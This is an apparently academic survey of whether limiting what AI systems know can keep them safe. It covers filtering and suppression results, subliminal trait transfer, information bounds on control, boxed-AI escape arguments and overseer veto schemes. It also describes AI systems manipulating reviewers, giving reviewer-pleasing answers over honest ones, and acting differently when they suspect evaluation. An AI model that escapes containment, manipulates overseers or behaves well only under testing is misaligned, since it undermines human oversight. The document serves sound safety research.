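The two studies of scale differ on one trend. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues explain that their larger protein models learned faster per step but started further behind. The number of pretraining tokens may also explain part of the difference. All the protein models trained on the same number, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Their largest model had roughly 30 times the pretraining text of their smallest, so the share could fall thirtyfold even if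 recovery always took the same number of tokens.

### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no reason to stay bad at the withheld subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added one. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results at 1 billion parameters:

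| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

With suppression, relearning the withheld material took 20 times as much training as with document filtering alone, up from 3 times at 113 million parameters. General performance hardly fell, although performance in biology fell somewhat. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model caught up during the test. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the attack.

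Poor performance was again an unreliable sign that a model lacked knowledge. In one variant, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimiser's running averages, which help set the size and direction of each step. The resulting model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

Suppression also makes the model's weights depend on the withheld documents, because the model is trained on them to predict them badly. That may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, but it would defeat the barrier's purpose if the documents were private medical records.

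### What complete filtering guarantees

Suppose a filter makes no mistakes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, worked out what follows. Let $D_H$ be the withheld sample, $D_S$ the remaining data and $\Theta$ the trained weights. If the two samples are independent and training uses only $D_S$, the data-processing inequality gives

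$$I(D_H;\Theta)=0.$$

The weights hold no information about which examples the withheld sample contains, but they may still hold a great deal that helps with learning it. For example, if someone picks two sets of French books independently, the weights of a model trained on one set have zero mutual information with the choice of the other, even though the model has already learned French from the first set.

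Rosati and colleagues prove with a small example that zero information sets no useful minimum on how long later learning takes. The input $x$ is 1 or −1, and the right answer is $x$ itself. The model outputs $ax$, and it starts with $a=0$ because it has never trained on this task. Its output is always 0 and gives no information about the answer. Its loss is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

whose slope at $a=0$ is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and every answer is now correct. The model learned the task at once because its input was already in the right form.

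Relearning time can also change while the information in the weights stays the same. Suppose a model with a single weight $a$ trains once on a secret label $Y$, which is 1 or −1, with a step size of one half, so that $a=Y/2$. Training on three harmless examples labeled 0 then halves the weight three times, to $Y/16$. The model would now take longer to relearn the label because its output is close to zero, but the sign of the weight still reveals the label completely.

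The theorem rules out a guarantee based on mutual information alone. A guarantee would also need conditions on how the model changes during fine-tuning. Filtering can still slow an attacker in practice. Rosati and colleagues report that the difference in relearning speed between the *Deep Ignorance* models depends partly on how the weights express the same function, so missing information may not fully explain it.

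### Subliminal learning

The theorem also assumes that the retained data are independent of the withheld information, but a filter that judges text by its meaning can leave the two dependent. Subliminal learning is the clearest example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original set-up, in which a language model, the teacher, is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats, but a student model trained on those numbers sometimes begins to favour cats too. The original experiments found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model.

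The first explanation was that teacher and student start from the same weights, so training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the teacher's own change, whatever the output is about. The original study found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that it is not. They used small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much these students typically exceeded their own matched control.

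| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is far above chance, but transfer between unrelated models is usually weak. Some of the strongest cases came after long training that also damaged the student's language skills. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all of a student's weights, so the effect does not require LoRA, which saves compute by training only small add-on matrices.

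Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. In the Pythia models, these random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In the larger OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%, and earlier work on chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others. A filter would have to detect patterns in both frequency and order without knowing which preference they encode.

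Transfer also depends on how far each model's pretraining has gone. In Pythia, it stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. A teacher made from one model's checkpoint at step 85,000 influenced later checkpoints more than it influenced a student made from the same checkpoint. A developer who tests a teacher on one student and finds no transfer could therefore still see the trait appear in another.

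In a related method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. The researchers kept animal words out of the text, but the teacher's probabilities for those words still reached the student. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the training loss cut the transfer sharply. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, possibly through related words that were still in the loss. The tests covered only harmless preferences, for animals, trees and colours, and most used models with 160 million parameters.

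## Arguments about containing capable systems by limiting what they know

Even an information barrier that never leaks won't contain a dangerous system if the system can do harm without the withheld information. The argument for containing a system by limiting what it knows has four premises.

1. To steer something towards a chosen outcome, whether a person or a power grid, a system has to suit its actions to how that thing works, so it needs a model of it.
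2. A model requires information about the thing.
3. That information can come only from training and design, from later observations, and from reasoning about both.
4. Developers control the training, the design and the observations.

If all four hold, developers can limit what a system influences by limiting what it knows. Containment more often restricts outputs, such as which programs a system may run, but a clever enough system may get around those restrictions. Restrictions on inputs seem to hold however intelligent the system is.

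Arguments that a system needs a model of what it controls often rely on the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Under the theorem, the best possible regulator that adds no needless randomness acts as if it first worked out the state of the thing it controls and then chose its action. But a system can do damage without being an optimal regulator, just as a person can set off a bomb while knowing very little about what it will destroy.

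### The bound in bits

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned the link between information and influence into an inequality. They measure control by how far it reduces entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the state $X$ of the thing being controlled. For a controller $C$ that acts on what it observes, the reduction satisfies

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\le \Delta H_{\text{open}}+I(X;C),$$

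where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that a controller can achieve without observing anything. Each bit of observation therefore adds at most one bit of control.

Their example is a switch that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. If the odds are even, a blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the odds are still even after a flip. A controller that sees the switch can flip it whenever it is 1, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its observation is right only 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

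If a blind controller can also set the switch to 0 whatever its state, it can remove the whole bit and, as Touchette and Lloyd point out, no longer needs any information. Many harmful acts are like this. Erasing a disk, for instance, doesn't require knowing what is on it.

The bound is more useful when the object being controlled keeps drifting. Suppose the object lies somewhere in a one-centimetre range, and that range at least doubles with each step, whatever the controller does. To keep the object within one centimetre, the controller needs at least one new bit of information at every step. Without observations, it would lose control. This suggests the milder restriction of delaying information instead of withholding it. News that arrives a day late would severely impair a system that trades shares but hardly affect one that designs drugs.

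A few bits of information can still greatly increase a system's control when access depends on a secret. Suppose a system can write a million bits into a computer, but only with a random 50-bit password. If it guesses, it succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. If it learns the password, it controls all million bits, so 50 bits of information add nearly a million bits of control.

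The inequality holds in this example only if $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that blind action could achieve from any starting point, including one where the guess happens to be right. That maximum is already a million bits, so the inequality places no useful limit on how much knowing the password can help.

Defenders of input restriction can reply that a password is useless to a system that doesn't know what the lock protects or how to exploit it. On their view, the system stays contained as long as

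$$I_T<I_{\text{escape}},$$

where $I_T$ is all the relevant information it holds at time $T$, including what it learned in training, and $I_{\text{escape}}$ is the least it would need to escape. This is close to true by definition, but developers can't measure either quantity. A crude camera installed only to receive instructions might also pick up vibrations from nearby voices. And general rules are short. A law of physics takes few bits to write down and applies everywhere, so a small amount of information can cover a large part of the world.

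Current language models are poor candidates for this kind of containment because their training text already describes people, computers and institutions at length. The argument fits systems with much narrower training, such as the protein models in the filtering experiments.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues against the assumption that a system with little data must know little. In the story, humanity is in the position of the boxed AI. Stars brighten and dim in a pattern that delivers one bit per second, and after about a month and a half people have 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

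People notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 32 bits and again every 16,384 bits. They infer that the message is a picture, and a leading theory is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and supports that theory, and later pictures help people work out the senders' physics. They then infer the senders' psychology, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and trick one sender into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines. The senders live so slowly that only three of their days have passed since communication began.

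Yudkowsky accepts that anyone can learn only so much from a given amount of data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is high. Twenty bits could pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and thirty could pick out one of about a billion. He argues that people hear "bounded" and imagine a bound of familiar size, but bounds can be very large, as with the power of a supernova.

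His boldest claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He doesn't claim that it would prefer relativity to Newton's theory, and the frames couldn't justify that preference, however intelligent the system was. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. The system would also have to work out from the same frames that it was looking through a camera at an object on a planet. Still, a shortlist of hypotheses may be enough to make a contained system dangerous if it can test them later.

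The story is a thought experiment, and its people have ten years to study each of the early pictures. Two real programs have recovered physical laws from narrow data, but in both cases the researchers had chosen data that displayed the laws clearly. Science Focus, a popular science magazine, describes a Cornell program that learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum in 2009. In 2018, an MIT program derived the laws of several simulated worlds from the motion of a bouncing ball.

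Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

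If a system passed the test, that would show that a capable reasoner can reach a discovery that was withheld from it. The result would be much weaker support for the falling-apple argument, because physicists in 1911 already had special relativity, Einstein's early work on gravity and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Like a backtest, the test also depends on keeping out later information, and a single modern preface in the training text could reveal the answer.

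### Computation in place of observation

Restricting what a system observes doesn't restrict what it can calculate from the information it already has. By Shannon's measure, anyone who knows the number 8,633 has complete information about its prime factors, because they can only be 89 and 97. But a person who hasn't factored the number doesn't know them. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference, since it measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract.

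This gap weakens the third and fourth premises. Developers control the observations, but a system that reasons for longer can learn more from the same observations. It might predict its operators using a little data and a lot of computation, or a lot of data and simple statistics. Limiting only its data or only its computation would therefore not rule out such predictions.

One proposed remedy limits "logical information", meaning what a system learns by computing instead of observing. Before the system runs a computation $X$, an overseer estimates how much the result $x$ would improve predictions about a forbidden subject $H$, such as how the operators will respond to a plan. If $K$ is the list of results so far, the overseer compares

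$$P(H\mid K)\quad\text{with}\quad P(H\mid K,\,X=x)$$

and vetoes the computation if the second estimate is much sharper. The system could then think hard about chemistry, for instance, while learning almost nothing about the people who will read its designs.

The scheme has serious flaws. The system learns from a veto that the computation has something to do with people. If the overseer can already predict the operators unaided, no computation will seem to add to what it knows about them, and it will approve them all. Results that are harmless on their own may become revealing in combination as the list grows. An approved computation could even contain a capable reasoner that searches for outputs the overseer will misjudge.

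A deeper difficulty is that a system needs information about people to do useful work for them. For example, finding a cancer treatment that the operators will accept reveals something about what they accept. An overseer strict enough to block all such information would also block the treatment.

### Systems that do not model humans

Keeping a system ignorant of human psychology is a narrower goal than keeping it ignorant of the world. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for the narrower goal with the example of an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. The developers first run it on invented cities, and its designs look good to them. They have less reason to trust that impression if the system knows what looks good to people.

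Suppose that half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, they might also approve 10% of the bad ones, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned what reviewers like and they now approve 60% of the bad designs, that chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=60\%.$$

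The human check has become less independent of what it checks. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of studying the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of understanding.

A system that knows little about humans should also find it harder to manipulate them, because a good psychological model would let it predict which mistakes its overseers will make. Limiting this knowledge may also reduce the damage from programming errors. A sign error in a system built to solve abstract puzzles would probably do less harm than the same error in a system built to satisfy human preferences, because the second system might then work directly against those preferences.

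These advantages are matters of degree. When developers repeatedly reject a flawed design and try a modified one, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they don't notice, even if no version models humans. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that directly optimises for approval.

The more serious objection is that a system given little information about people may be of little use to them. A system that designs a transport network without knowing anything about passengers will need an unusually complete specification, and people tend to leave out things they care about. Information about people is also hard to exclude completely, since even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video,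 which would make the system less likely to develop models of humans. But it leaves open how to use such a system's abilities to benefit people.

### Hiding facts about humans to encourage honest answers

Christiano examined a different use for limiting what a system knows. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. It might learn to report what it believes, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both policies earn the same reward when people judge correctly, but they give different answers when people are mistaken.

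In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considers whether developers could make the instrumental policy harder to learn by withholding facts about people and the training process. A system with no information about humans would have no human model to reuse, so honest answers might be easier to learn.

He expects the barrier to leak in practice. Buildings, tools and other human artefacts reveal which concepts people find natural, so a system can learn something about human reasoning without reading about psychology. Training might then produce a policy somewhere between honesty and prediction.

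The barrier fails even when nothing leaks from the environment, because the training questions and their approved answers show how people describe the world. A system can learn from them to translate its own picture of the world into the human one, including people's mistakes. Developers can't withhold this information without giving up the training. They also need the system to learn some of that translation, because overseers can only use answers expressed in concepts they understand.

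Christiano also objects to "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He concludes that hiding information probably isn't a good solution and prefers methods that would work even if the system understood people well. He concedes that hiding information defeats the particular arguments he had given for why honesty is hard to learn, and says he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

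Developers would also struggle to verify that the facts were hidden. A reply to the post points out that mutual information requires a quantity that varies, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. The usual problem with probes also applies, since a strong one might learn the facts about humans from its own training data and a weak one might miss them.

### Hiding the fact that a test is under way

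Safety tests often depend on withholding from the model the fact that it is being tested. A model that works this out might behave well only while it expects someone to be checking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This rate needs a baseline from ordinary use, because a model that asked itself the question just as often there would get a similar figure without being able to tell tests from real work.

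It also matters whether a model that suspects it is being tested acts differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence linking a concrete choice to the model internally treating the situation as a test. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the changes in behaviour were, or whether they made the model look safer or less safe than it is.
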